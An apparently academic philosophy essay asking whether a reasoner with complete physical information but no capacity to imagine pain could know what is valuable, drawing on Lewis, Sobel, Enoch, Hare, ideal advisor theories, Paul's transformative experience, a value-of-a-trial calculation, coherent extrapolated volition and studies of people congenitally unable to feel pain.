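Lewis took valuing a thing to be desiring to desire it, as Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?*. Defining valuing as believing the thing to be valuable would be circular. Valuing a thing can't just be wanting it either, because people often want things they wish they didn't want. Suppose Ruth wants to call off the operation whenever she pictures the operating theatre, but thinks her fear is silly and would like to be rid of it. She doesn't value avoiding the operation, because she wishes she didn't want to avoid it.

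The ideal conditions are those of the fullest imaginative acquaintance, where someone vividly imagines what it would be like for the thing to be realized. If Ruth says that a working arm is worth any amount of pain but has never tried to imagine three months of that pain, her claim is poor evidence of what is valuable. Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that Lewis required only completely accurate powers of imagination, not knowledge of every true proposition.

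Who "we" are depends on how many people share the relevant dispositions. If nearly everyone would value relief from severe pain under ideal conditions, Ruth can speak for nearly everyone when she calls it a value. Nolan notes that someone who calls a thing valuable speaks only for himself if no one else shares his dispositions.

Lewis called the theory subjective because it analyses value in terms of our attitudes. People can still be wrong about what is valuable, since they can be wrong about what they would value if they imagined it properly. Lewis admitted that the theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different.

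### Knowing the answer without being able to reach it

On this theory, facts about value are facts about human psychology. To find out whether relief from Ruth's pain is a value, the learner has to work out what people would desire to desire if they imagined her pain as fully as possible. Perhaps nobody has ever imagined it that fully, but the learner's data also cover hypothetical cases, so it can work out the answer if there is one. Premise 4 of the master argument, that the physical facts settle the facts about value, is therefore true on Lewis's theory if the physical facts settle the psychological ones.

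But the learner cannot put itself in the ideal conditions, because no amount of information would enable it to imagine pain. So even if it came to desire to desire Ruth's relief, it would be like someone who praises a life he can't picture. It would value the right thing, but its valuing would not be evidence that the thing was valuable.

The learner would know more about what is valuable than any human being, but could not learn any of it from its own responses. Ruth is in nearly the opposite position. She can imagine being in pain, but she can't check whether she has imagined it fully enough, or know for certain what she would value if she had. If the pain is unlike anything she has felt, she may not be able to imagine it at all. The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks that some experiences can't be imagined by anyone who hasn't had them, although Kind questions whether imagination is so limited.

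Not every value involves a feeling. A learner that can reason without limit could presumably study an elegant proof as closely as any mathematician. But people may value proofs partly for the pleasure of suddenly understanding something, which the learner can't imagine.

The learner can completely describe the position of an ideal judge, including the verdict that anyone in it would reach, without occupying it. Someone who occupies the position has the desires that make up the verdict. Similarly, a tone-deaf piano tuner with an electronic meter can tell that a string is flat and correct it, though it doesn't sound flat to him. He knows that the string is flat, and it would be odd to say that he had only learned this from other people.

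The comparison is imperfect because the tuner's meter measures a frequency, and a string can have the wrong frequency even if nobody hears it. On Lewis's theory, by contrast, relief is valuable only because of how people would respond to it. The learner is more like a tuner in a world where "flat" means only "would sound flat to people with good hearing". That tuner could still know which strings were flat, but we might hesitate to say he was judging the sound himself.

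### Whether that is a judgement of value

On Lewis's theory, the learner's conclusion is a judgement of value, because "relief is a value" is true if people have the right dispositions, and the learner knows that they do. The theory does not require this judgement to motivate the learner to help Ruth. Lewis thought that value and motivation were conceptually connected, but Nolan shows that the connection is indirect. What is valuable is what we would desire to desire under ideal conditions. Someone will be motivated to pursue it if her circumstances are close to ideal and her desires match the desires she wants to have. The learner's circumstances are far from ideal, and it may have no such desires.

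Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, discusses what she calls the "So What?" objection to theories like Lewis's. If Ruth asks whether something she cares about is really valuable, and learns only that she would be disposed to value it, she may wonder why that should settle anything. Svavarsdóttir says Ruth might want the correct answer, in which case she should be glad of an oracle who could tell her. Or she might want to go through an exercise of thinking and feeling, in which case the oracle's answer would spoil it, like being told who the murderer is at the start of a thriller. Svavarsdóttir recommends that defenders of Lewis's kind of theory choose the second interpretation of what Ruth wants.

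The learner could accurately tell Ruth what she would want to want if she fully imagined both the pain and the working arm. That may be exactly what she needs if she has to give the surgeon an answer by Friday. But the learner could not guide her through imagining them by doing it first itself, and she might accept its answer without coming to care about what it recommended. On the second interpretation, the learner can answer questions of value but can't raise them for itself in the way people do.

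Svavarsdóttir also doubts that Lewis described our ordinary concept of value. Lewis argued that when we investigate values, we ignore the possibility that they differ from what we are disposed to value, and that we ignore it because there is no such possibility. Her counterexample is someone who cares a lot about spotless surroundings but doubts that they have great value. Lewis could reply that this person does not want to care so much, or would stop caring after imagining a slightly messier house. But if the doubt could survive such a test, the learner could know what people would value without knowing what was valuable. Svavarsdóttir suggests that Lewis's theory might do better as a proposal for reforming the concept.

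Michael Smith, who took part in the 1989 symposium for which Lewis wrote his paper, thought that reason might require a learner to care. Smith (1989) started from the fact that reason requires us to want the means to our ends. Someone who believes that it is desirable to stop an alarm, and that he can stop it by pressing a button, violates a norm of reason if he has no desire to press the button. Smith thought morality might work similarly. According to what he called the principle of limited altruism, if you can relieve someone's pain by doing something, it is desirable to do it, at least other things being equal. If the principle is valid, anyone who believes that Ruth is in pain and that he can relieve it, but has no desire to do so, is irrational.

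The principle requires a belief that someone is in pain, which the learner has, but it does not require anyone to imagine the pain. So if Smith is right, a learner that reasons perfectly would want to help Ruth even if it could not imagine what she was going through. But he claimed only to have shown what form an answer would take. He allowed that the philosopher Philippa Foot might be right to doubt that any such principles exist, and he thought that if none do, claims that actions are right are strictly speaking false.

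Lewis thought we gain nothing by classifying the disposition to value genuine values as part of rationality. On his view, an indifferent learner makes no mistake in reasoning. Smith explicitly disagreed. He thought that people who keep the rules of etiquette don't really suppose that those who couldn't care less are in error. They say "He isn't one of us" and avoid them. Smith thought morality was different, but if Lewis was right, we might regard an indifferent learner in the same way.

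### How this differs from taking someone's word

A related dispute in aesthetics is about whether people can judge works of art they have not seen. Nanay, in *Acquaintance Principle, imagination, and mental imagery*, asks whether he could form a genuine aesthetic judgement of the television series *Squid Game* without having watched it. Richard Wollheim's Acquaintance Principle, which Nanay describes as the default position, implies that he could not, because aesthetic judgements must rest on first-hand experience. *Layered Imaginative Acquaintance* reports that several philosophers would accept a sufficiently detailed imagining as a substitute. The learner has not felt pain and cannot imagine it, so if the same principle applied to pain, the learner could only repeat other people's judgements.

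But the learner does more than take people's word for things. A patient who tells Ruth that the operation was worth it may be forgetful, or may want to justify having had it, and someone who trusts him can't easily check whether either is true. The learner can work out how much he remembers and whether remembering more would change his mind. It can also judge operations that nobody has had, and explain each verdict in terms of what people's brains do when they imagine pain.

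The learner's conclusions still depend on other people in that their responses set the standard. If half of all fully acquainted people would value something and half would not, the learner can report the split but can't take a side, because it has no response of its own. Ruth can at least find out what she herself would value. This limits what the learner can contribute, but not what it knows. In Lewis's limiting case, where people speak only for themselves, the learner can know what is valuable for each person in the dispute, even if nothing is valuable for the learner.

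### Why imagine things first?

Lewis's definition counts what people would value after imagining things fully, not what they value now. In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asked what justifies this idealization. His target was subjectivism, the view that our attitudes make things good for us. Sobel, who defended subjectivism in reply, explains the challenge with Enoch's example of a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check that your watch has a good battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. But if it were three o'clock simply because the watch showed three, a new battery couldn't make the watch more accurate. Similarly, improving people's imaginations makes sense if imagination helps them detect values that are already there. But if people's desires make things valuable, Enoch saw no reason to improve those desires first.

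Lewis pointed out that people try to imagine an option more fully when they are unsure whether it would be good. Enoch replied that the best explanation is that they assume, perhaps falsely, that imagining helps them track independent facts about value. He conceded that subjectivists are in a stronger position if they admit they are revising ordinary thought rather than describing it. Sobel counts Lewis among those who offered their theories as revisions.

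Sobel's main reply is that idealization does track independent facts, but these are facts about what an option would be like, not about how good it is. Suppose we want to find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. We might vary the order of the flavours and have her rinse her mouth between tastes, so that toothpaste or the previous spoonful doesn't affect the result. We can choose these precautions without any idea which flavour should win. They are meant to give her an accurate impression of each flavour, and her liking then determines which one wins.

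Sobel argues that without an accurate impression of an option, a person's desire isn't really for the option as it is. If Ruth pictures the three months as something like a sprained wrist, she is willing to go through the sprain, not through what will actually happen. He quotes Henry Sidgwick's requirement that the person have a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual". He also denies that subjectivists should start by favouring actual desires. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" is appealing to what the child would want, which doesn't impose an alien standard on the child.

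If Enoch is right that imagining tracks independent values, the learner lacks a means of detecting them. It can study the judgments other people reach by imagining, but if human imagination were systematically misleading about value, neither the learner nor anyone else could discover this just by collecting more of those judgments. If Sobel is right, this is less of a problem, because the verdicts of well-informed people do not track anything further. Donald Hubin's version of subjectivism, which Sobel discusses, would make the learner's task easier still. On Hubin's view, someone who is disappointed to get what she thought she wanted never had a basic desire for it. Imagining an option would then mostly help Ruth discover desires she already has, and the learner could look for those in her brain.

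### Accuracy without extra facts

Sobel counts an accurate impression of how an option would feel among the relevant facts. The ability hypothesis separates the impression from the facts. The learner has every fact about what Ruth's three months will be like and lacks only the impression. If the impression contains no further fact, the impression can't be accurate by being true, as a belief can.

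An ability theorist could say instead that an imagining is accurate if it resembles the experience. If imagining pain makes a faint copy of it, as Papineau thinks, some copies are closer than others. This preserves Sobel's answer to Enoch, since we can find out whether two states are alike without deciding what is valuable. The learner could even compare Ruth's brain state as she imagines the third month with the state she will be in when it comes, and warn her if she is picturing something too mild. It could therefore tell which people were qualified to judge the pain, though it could never be one of them.

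But imagining severe pain is never like feeling it in every respect. If it hurt as much, Ruth couldn't think clearly about the operation, and she also has to imagine three months in much less than three months. We therefore have to decide which differences matter. If we choose how vivid the imagining should be so that Ruth makes the decision we already think best for her, Enoch is right that the idealization is rigged. Requiring imagined pain to produce the same desires as real pain also causes a problem, because someone in severe pain may want only for it to stop, and the value to Ruth of ten years with a working arm shouldn't depend only on what she would want at that moment.

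Vogt (2026) offers a more modest standard in *Deliberative Imagination*. She thinks the imagination we use to make decisions should respond to evidence, as beliefs should. If the surgeon tells Ruth that the pain is worst at night, Ruth should change what she is imagining. Vogt points out that imperfect imagination can still help us decide, for example when we ask whether we can manage the stairs to the seventh floor. This seems right about most decisions, perhaps including Ruth's. But it doesn't complete Lewis's definition, because he used the fullest imaginative acquaintance to say what a value *is*, and a standard of "good enough for the purpose" leaves open what the purpose requires.

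Sobel's argument about misdirected desires also works less well for the learner than for Ruth. She may picture the pain wrongly, but the learner doesn't picture it at all. If it came to want her to have the operation, it would want the operation exactly as it will be, down to the last nerve impulse. Sobel would say that this desire still lacks a phenomenological understanding of its object. But if the ability hypothesis is true, that understanding wouldn't correct an error or add a missing fact. A more plausible reason for requiring it is that imagining pain engages our desires, whereas a description may leave them unchanged. That is a good reason to ask people to imagine things before they decide, but it means that imagining helps by letting the facts affect what they want rather than by giving them more facts.

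### Hare on knowing another person's suffering

R. M. Hare thought that imagining someone's suffering fully could not fail to affect what we want. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he argued that we cannot fully know what another person is suffering without acquiring a preference that matches theirs. The preference is about what should happen to us if we were in their position. In Ruth's case, her surgeon might consider two statements:

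1. If I were in Ruth's position, with her preferences, I would want this pain to stop.
2. I now want this pain to stop in the hypothetical case in which I am in Ruth's position.

The first statement is about what the surgeon would want in other circumstances, and the second is about what he wants now. Hare claimed that the surgeon cannot fully know the first unless the second is true, and that the two desires must be equally strong. He held this partly because he thought that anyone who thinks of the person in pain as *me* already takes that person's side. He then argued that moral judgements must apply equally to all similar cases, whoever is in them, so the surgeon must give Ruth's actual pain the same weight as his own hypothetical pain.

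The claim about knowledge allows for a torturer who vividly imagines his victim's pain and enjoys it, since he presumably still wants very much not to be tortured himself. He resists only the second step, from his own hypothetical case to the victim's actual one. A counterexample would be someone who vividly imagined *being* the victim and did not mind the prospect. Vogt observes that we can imagine things that leave us neutral, or that we aren't sure we would like. But her point is about imagining in general, and severe pain may be an exception. If imagining pain re-creates some of the urge to escape it, someone who felt no such urge would not have fully imagined the pain.

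Hare could say the same of anyone who seemed to know and not care. But if not caring is enough to show that someone's knowledge is incomplete, Hare's claim is true only because of how he uses "know". He needs a separate way to tell whether the knowledge is complete. The ability hypothesis supplies one, because we can test whether someone recognizes the pain when it comes and correctly predicts how she will react to it. It seems possible to pass these tests and still not share the preference.

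Suppose the operation has gone ahead and Ruth's recovery depends on painful exercises. She has done them before and can imagine tomorrow's session almost perfectly. She knows that she will want to stop halfway through, but she now wants the physiotherapist to keep her going. So she fully knows what she will want, but does not now want that desire to be satisfied. Hare might answer that she has to take account of everything she will want, including a working arm. That may be the right way to decide what is best for her, but it gives up the simple claim that fully knowing about a desire means sharing it. Lewis's theory handles the case more easily. Ruth will want to stop but does not want to want it, so she does not value stopping.

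The learner knows that Ruth wants the pain to stop, how strongly she wants it, and that it would want the same if it were in her position. If that counts as full knowledge, Hare's claim is false, because nothing guarantees that the learner has any preference about the matter. If it doesn't count, the knowledge Hare had in mind does not consist of information. An ability theorist should probably choose the second option and read Hare as claiming that anyone who fully *imagines* being in Ruth's position will want the pain to stop.

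This reading also fits better with Lewis's other views. Nolan notes that Lewis explained action by beliefs and desires together, and argued against theories on which certain beliefs amount to desires. These views would be hard to reconcile with information that nobody could have without wanting something, but not with an act of imagination that includes a faint desire. On this reading, however, Hare's claim offers no way to make the learner care by telling it more.

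The learner could still have a standing desire to bring about whatever Ruth would value under full imaginative acquaintance. It would then want to relieve her pain without being able to imagine it. Nolan, making a different point, describes a soldier who plants a flag on a hill because he wants to follow orders, not because he ever valued having flags on hills. Similarly, the learner might help Ruth as reliably as a friend would, but only because her relief was among the things she would value.

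## Weighing experiences and lives one has not had

Ruth cannot decide whether to have the operation just by knowing that relief from severe pain is valuable, because she has to weigh the pain against the use of her arm. She has not experienced some of what she has to compare, and the learner has experienced none of it.

### From competent judges to ideal advisors

An old suggestion is to ask someone who has tried both. John Stuart Mill proposed that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who know both. Sobel thinks this "competent judges" test inspired a family of theories on which what is good for a person is what she would want if she knew enough. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, builds up such a theory in stages. Applied to Ruth, they go roughly as follows:

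1. Something is good for Ruth if she wants it. But she may want a drug only because she doesn't know its long-term effects.
2. Something is good for Ruth if she would want it with full information. But she also has to understand the information, and to choose between two films she needs to know how each would affect her. Shemmer thinks only someone who had seen them could know that.
3. Something is good for Ruth if she would want it after experiencing all the lives open to her, with whatever intelligence she needed to understand them. But this improved Ruth may have come to love proving theorems, which hardly makes mathematics good for the actual Ruth.
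4. Something is good for Ruth if the improved Ruth, thinking about the actual Ruth's situation, would want the actual Ruth to want it.

Richard Brandt's 1979 theory is closer to the earlier stages. He counted the desires that would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant information. Peter Railton reached the fourth stage in 1986, and Connie Rosati later called theories like his "ideal advisor" theories.

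These theories require experience as well as information because, as Sobel argued against Enoch, a desire formed without an accurate impression of an option isn't really a desire for that option. The essay *On the limits of idealized values* lists access to all relevant information and vivid imaginative acquaintance as separate ways of idealizing someone. The ability hypothesis gives a reason to keep them separate. The learner has never watched a film as people do, but it can work out from Ruth's nervous system that the second film would bore her. Knowing how a film would affect someone therefore does not require having seen it, contrary to what Shemmer assumes.

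### Living every life

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach is unworkable. He posed a dilemma about how the advisor learns what the possible lives are like. She could read reports of them, but if reports can't convey the taste of Vegemite, they presumably can't convey forty years of marriage. So she has to live the lives herself.

The advisor might live the lives one after another and remember them all, but then the early lives would affect the later ones. Sobel's example is that someone who has had many first kisses can't experience another as she would have if she had never kissed anyone. *Phenomenal Well-Being* (Campbell 2006) gives the example of several lives that include 1963, in which news of President Kennedy's assassination would shock the advisor only the first time.

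Alternatively, she might forget each life before starting the next, and get all her memories back at the end. She would then live each life as its owner would, but judge it from memory, alongside all the others. As the LessWrong post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* explains, Sobel thought that suddenly recalling a life from such a different point of view might be very unlike living it, and that the process might drive her insane. We could require the advisor to stay sane, but perhaps anyone enough like Ruth to speak for her would go mad, in which case Ruth has no ideal advisor.

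Sobel had two further objections. One is that people change, so Ruth at twenty, at sixty and in the second month after the operation would each have a different advisor, and these advisors might disagree. The other is that an advisor who has lived far better lives might think Ruth would be better off dead, much as someone might think death better than living with severe brain damage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, suggested in a comment on the post that such an advisor would be giving too much weight to loss. People typically weigh a loss about two to two and a half times as heavily as an equal gain, so Ruth's life looks terrible to someone who sees it as a step down. An advisor who judged outcomes, not changes from her own position, would avoid this mistake. The learner has less reason to make it because it has no better life to compare with Ruth's.

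### Whose advice is it?

Rosati doubted that people should listen to their advisors. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, describes someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs empathy to understand how this makes them feel. But if she has none herself, she may not care what an empathetic advisor wants for her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like her to. Don Loeb also thought a fully informed counterpart would be so unlike the actual person that it was hard to see how the counterpart's wishes, even for that person, could matter to the person's good.

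Rosati also argued that the notion of such an advisor is incoherent. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop, whereas choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream doesn't change our tastes. Anyone who could fully appreciate both lives would have to adapt so completely to each that she had no personality of her own left with which to prefer one of them. Norlin thinks Rosati showed only that such a person is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible.

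Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati that the changes people would go through in becoming fully informed are beneficial, so the advisor keeps her authority. This may be true, but if we define what is good for Ruth by what her advisor wants, we can't first assume that the advisor has changed for the better. Shemmer finds a related circularity in Railton's theory. The advisor has to adjust her own desires to fit Ruth's circumstances, and full information does not guarantee that she will do this kindly. She might want leisure for herself and hard work for Ruth. If we require her to be benevolent, we require her to want what is good for Ruth, which the theory was supposed to define.

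Norlin suggests that we could ask what people would want if they knew everything they were capable of knowing, instead of everything there is to know. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, also defends informed preferences without requiring them to be fully informed. He argues that information comes in degrees and that how much a person needs can depend on the choice. This seems a sensible way to avoid the odder problems about living every life. But it helps Ruth more than it helps the learner, because Ruth has felt some pain. If choosing well requires even a little acquaintance with pain, the learner still falls short.

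### Ranking lives by how they feel

Campbell keeps the advisor who lives every life and then forgets it, but asks her the easier question of which life was more satisfying, meaning how good it felt on the whole, rather than which she would want Ruth to have. Campbell thinks there is already a fact about this, so different advisors who lived the same lives should agree. If so, it doesn't matter that Ruth has many possible advisors. It doesn't matter much what the advisor is like either, since even a laboratory rat might be able to compare two experiences by pressing levers.

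The advisor compares the lives two at a time, as often as she likes. A life gets two points for each win, one for each comparison that is too close to call, and none for each loss. Suppose she can't tell whether life X or life Y was more satisfying, or whether Y or Z was, but is sure that X was more satisfying than Z. X gets three points, Y two and Z one, so she can rank all three lives even though two of the three comparisons were too close to call.

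Loeb objected that repetition might leave the advisor bored or bitter. Campbell replies that the advisor forgets the earlier repetitions, so each time is like the first. Another worry is that she might remember the lives in a way that suits her own personality. Campbell replies that she can go back and check.

This avoids many of the difficulties, partly because Campbell ranks lives only by how they feel from the inside, which leaves out what made the original question hard. He admits that the most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's, and that a good advisor wouldn't want that life for that person.

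It also seems to make the advisor unnecessary. If a life's satisfaction depends on what happens in the brain from moment to moment, the learner can calculate the ranking without living any of the lives. Anton Tupa, who defended a desire-based theory of well-being in his 2006 doctoral dissertation, thought an ideal judge could do something like this for well-being in general. He argued that the judge could assess a life perfectly with propositional knowledge alone, without taking up the point of view of the person living it. He could not see how knowing what something is like was evaluative in any important sense.

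An ability theorist can agree with Tupa that no fact about value is missing. But if Ruth's good is what an advisor would *want* for her, and the advisor needs imagination to engage those desires, an advisor who can't imagine anything may lack suitable desires. The learner would then have to work out what a suitable advisor would want, as it could with Lewis's ideal judges.

### What changes if the advisor lacks only abilities

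If the ability hypothesis is true, an advisor with complete reports has to live Ruth's possible lives only to gain abilities, not information. This makes Sobel's dilemma less severe. Shemmer summarizes part of Sobel and Rosati's case as the claim that a fully informed person would have to occupy conflicting points of view at the same time, which is impossible. But a person can have abilities that can't be used together, as a translator can speak Finnish and Portuguese but not both at once. In the same way, an advisor might be able to imagine both a sadist's pleasure in causing suffering and a philanthropist's pleasure in relieving it. Campbell concedes that nobody could fully appreciate both at once, but points out that nobody can fully taste chocolate and strawberry ice cream at once either, and we still compare them. Rosati's chameleon also looks less peculiar, since an actor can play a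 saint one day and a murderer the next and still have his own opinion about which he would rather be.

Some abilities may be incompatible, though. To imagine a first kiss accurately, the advisor must set aside what she knows about kissing. People can do this to some extent, but someone who had lived ten thousand lifetimes might not be able to. The ability hypothesis doesn't guarantee that one mind could imagine every human life well.

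Even when someone has both abilities, using one may interfere with the other. If Ruth spends the morning imagining the third month of pain, she may find it hard in the afternoon to imagine how much she would enjoy gardening with a good arm. If she starts with the gardening, the pain may seem minor. Psychologists vary the order when they find effects like this. The learner can calculate what Ruth would choose after imagining the options in either order, and how closely each imagining resembles the experience. But if she would imagine them equally accurately in both orders and still choose differently, we can't use accuracy to decide which choice should count.

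### The missing scale

Even if the advisor imagines everything perfectly and nothing interferes, she still has to compare the pain and the working arm on one scale, and being able to imagine each of them does not give her that scale.

Two of Ruth's advisors illustrate the difficulty. One idealizes Ruth as she is before the operation and gives accepting it a value of 1 and refusing it a value of 0. The other idealizes her as she is in the second month and gives accepting 0 and refusing 1. The totals tie. But the numbers represent only what each advisor prefers, so we could triple the second advisor's numbers without changing her preferences, and refusing would then win by three to one. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* likens this to the old problem of comparing one person's well-being with another's, although here both sets of preferences belong to Ruth.

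Campbell thinks experiences share a scale, even ones as different as playing catch with your son and eating a good Thai meal. Suppose we make the meal steadily worse by putting a hair in the food, making the waiter rude, and adding far too much spice. At some point, a mother who has had both experiences will be sure that playing catch was better. So Campbell thinks that when we can't rank two experiences, they are just close together. The example shows that people can compare very different experiences when one is much better, but not that there is an exact answer in less clear cases. Campbell is careful not to rely on one. That may not be enough for Ruth, whose options could well be among the unclear cases.

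If Ruth's brain uses a common measure of how good or bad things feel, the learner can find it and use it to get the answer. But her brain might contain two measures that disagree. For example, one part might track how unpleasant she finds each moment, and another what she would give up to avoid it. The learner would then need an assumption about which measure matters, just as it needed assumptions to tell Ruth's values from her fears, and so would an advisor who had felt everything. The advisor might feel strongly that the arm was worth the pain, but that would reflect her own way of combining the two measures. Another advisor with the same abilities might combine them differently, and if no fact settles which of them is right, the learner isn't missing a fact about how to combine them.

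### Paul on transformative experience

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people often can't make such comparisons even for their own lives. Her best-known example is deciding whether to have a first child. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what something is like that she could not have known without having it, and personally transformative if it changes what she cares about. Having a child may do both. Her argument goes roughly like this:

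1. People want to make such decisions by considering what each future would be like for them and choosing the one with the highest expected value.
2. To do that, they need to know the "subjective value" of each future, which depends on what it would be like to live it.
3. They can't know what it would be like to have a child until they have one.
4. So they can't make the decision rationally in the way they want to.

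Paul recognizes that people can ask parents or read surveys, but these mostly describe how other people fared. Someone who relied on them alone would be ignoring her own perspective on her future. Paul suggests she instead ask whether she wants to *discover* what the new life is like.

The argument doesn't require that people learn a new fact when they have a child. A future parent who lacked only the ability to imagine parenthood still couldn't assign values by imagining it. But if no fact is missing, the value needn't be unknowable. The learner could work out from a woman's physical makeup how she would respond to her child at every moment for the next forty years. If subjective value depends on those responses, the learner would know that value in advance and could tell her. She might believe the learner without being able to imagine what made its claim true.

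Part of Paul's argument still holds. Real people don't have the learner's data, so they really are ignorant, though partly about themselves. Someone may also want to choose her future by imagining it rather than by asking an oracle, but that doesn't make the oracle's forecast less reliable.

Personal transformation is a harder problem because perfect foresight would not solve it. Imagine a woman who values her independence above almost anything and knows for certain that if she had a child, she would stop caring about it and be glad she had changed. She should not have the child by her present standards, but she should by her future ones. Even if she could imagine motherhood perfectly, she still wouldn't know which standards to use. The learner would face the same question, and as we have seen, neither information nor ability is guaranteed to provide a common scale.

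### What a trial is worth

People often deal with unfamiliar experiences by trying them. Economists have a simple way to calculate how much a trial is worth, and it shows how much of what people learn from experience is ordinary information.

Suppose Ruth has had the operation and can choose between two ways of controlling the pain. Option A is a familiar painkiller, which is worth 6 to her. Option B is an implanted nerve stimulator, which replaces much of the pain with a tingling feeling. If she finds the tingling pleasant, B is worth 10, and if she can't stand it, B is worth 0. She has never felt anything like it and thinks the two reactions are equally likely.

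Without a trial, B is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 on average, so she should choose A and get 6. Now suppose she can first wear a temporary stimulator for a day, with no drawbacks. Half the time she will like it and choose B, which gives her 10, and otherwise she will choose A and get 6. Her average is then ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8. The trial is therefore worth 8 − 6 = 2 to her, and she should accept it even if it has drawbacks, such as a dull day at the clinic, as long as they amount to less than 2.

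How much the trial is worth depends on how uncertain she was beforehand:

| Chance that she will like the tingling | Best choice without a trial | Average with a trial | Value of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 10% | 6 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 60% | 6 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 9 | 9.6 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The learner already knows from Ruth's nervous system whether she will like the tingling, so its case is either the first row or the last. It gains nothing from a trial when it chooses for her. Ruth gains nothing from one either if the learner tells her the answer and she believes it. Even a fairly accurate prediction from a doctor would remove most of the trial's value. If the doctor's tests raised the chance that Ruth would like the tingling from 50% to 90%, that value would fall from 2 to 0.6.

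The trial would still teach Ruth what the tingling is like, which the learner couldn't tell her. But in this calculation that knowledge is worth nothing in itself. Her decision improved because she found out that she likes the tingling, which is a fact about her. This makes it easy to overestimate what the learner lacks. People who say you have to try something to know whether it is worth it are usually right, but often only because they can't predict their own reactions any other way.

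The calculation assumes that a trial informs Ruth without changing her. As the economist Wang notes, standard analyses suggest that free information can't hurt an individual decision-maker, since she can always ignore it, though in practice people often avoid it. Experiences are harder to ignore. Someone who tries a first kiss can't have another first kiss, and nobody can have a child for a day and then be childless in quite the same way as before. The calculation also places the values 0, 6 and 10 on a single scale. If a trial changed what Ruth cared about, she would need new numbers afterwards, and we would again have to ask how to compare them with the old ones.

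### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that an advanced AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would agree in wanting if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* points out that working this out for humanity may require working it out for individuals first, which brings in most of the problems about ideal advisors. The proposal has an advantage over Railton's theory, which tries to say what a person's good *is* and so has to be right in every case. An extrapolation only has to be a good enough way of finding out what that good is.

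The post suggests simulating many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and letting some of them vote and trade as a kind of parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. No member has to live every life, so no one has to forget anything, and the votes combine the members' many views. But no member has enough experience to compare every life with their own. If most of the possible lives would drive the person mad, a parliament chosen at random would be mostly mad. And if the simulations are detailed enough, the members may be people to whom we have obligations. One commenter asked why a parliament should settle disagreements within a person when few people think that it settles how to compare the well-being of different people. A parliament does produce a decision, but the decision depends on how many seats each version gets, so the problem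 of the missing scale remains.

Yudkowsky questioned whether having lived a life qualifies someone to judge it. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but he didn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him any. He preferred to ask how his present values would judge the experiences he might have, including the experience of satisfying new desires. An AI that did this would need to predict the addict's craving accurately, but would not need to share it. However, it would favor the present self's values over the future self's, and a woman who would later be glad she had a child might wish the AI had not favored her earlier values.

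## Predicting what people value without sharing their experiences

Suppose Ruth's surgeon wants to know whether she will regret her operation six weeks after having it. He could imagine having a shoulder that hurts whenever he turns over in bed, notice how much he minds, and assume that Ruth would mind about as much. Or he could infer the answer from data, by looking up what earlier patients said at six weeks and adjusting for how Ruth differs from them.

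Imagining doesn't require a theory of how pain affects people, because the surgeon only has to notice how his own desires respond to the imagined situation. But he has to imagine the situation accurately enough, and Ruth has to be similar enough to him. Inferring requires data and a way of generalizing from them, but the surgeon doesn't have to picture or feel anything. Most people probably mix the two, starting from how they would react themselves and then correcting for what they know about the other person.

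The learner can't carry out Lewis's imaginative experiments, but it can still infer Ruth's reaction from its complete data if the ability hypothesis is true. Real forecasters have incomplete data, and how much imagination helps them is an empirical question.

### People who cannot feel pain

A few people are born with a nerve disorder that leaves them unable to feel physical pain. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, tested whether such people could judge how much pain others were in. *Misery and Empathy* (2006), a blog post about the experiment, gives the details. There were twelve patients, none of whom grimaced or pulled away when the researchers pricked them, pressed hard on them or applied heat of 50°C. They and a larger control group did three tasks:

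- They read about situations such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller or getting a mosquito bite, and rated how much each would hurt someone else. The patients' ratings did not differ from the controls'.
- They judged from people's facial expressions how much pain they were in. The two groups were again very similar.
- They watched clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a bar, in which they could neither see the victim's face nor hear any cries. The patients rated the victims' pain lower than the controls did, disagreed more among themselves, and found the clips less upsetting.

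The patients could have learned to do the first two tasks from other people. People talk about the dentist, and their faces show a good deal about how they feel. The patients differed from everyone else on the clips, where they had to work out from the fall itself how much it would hurt. Inference seems to work well when people have already said or shown how they react to something, and less well when the forecaster has only the event to go on.

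Danziger and colleagues concluded that people who have never felt pain may greatly underestimate it when emotional cues are missing. That is plausible, but nobody measured how much pain the gymnast felt. The patients gave lower ratings than other viewers, who might themselves have been wrong. The patients also rated only how much things hurt and did not have to predict what the victims would give up to avoid the pain, which is closer to what Ruth's surgeon needs to know.

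It's also unclear that the patients were only inferring. Those who scored higher on an emotional empathy questionnaire thought that other people were in more pain, but the controls showed no such relationship. In 2009 Danziger and two other colleagues scanned the brains of thirteen patients and thirteen controls while they looked at injured body parts and at faces in pain. According to CORDIS's *Brain-imaging technique can be used to assess empathy*, a news item from the European Union's research information service, the researchers asked participants to imagine how the person felt. The researchers expected weaker responses from the patients in the anterior insula and the mid-cingulate cortex, two regions that are active both when people are in pain and when they see others in pain, but the patients' responses there were normal.

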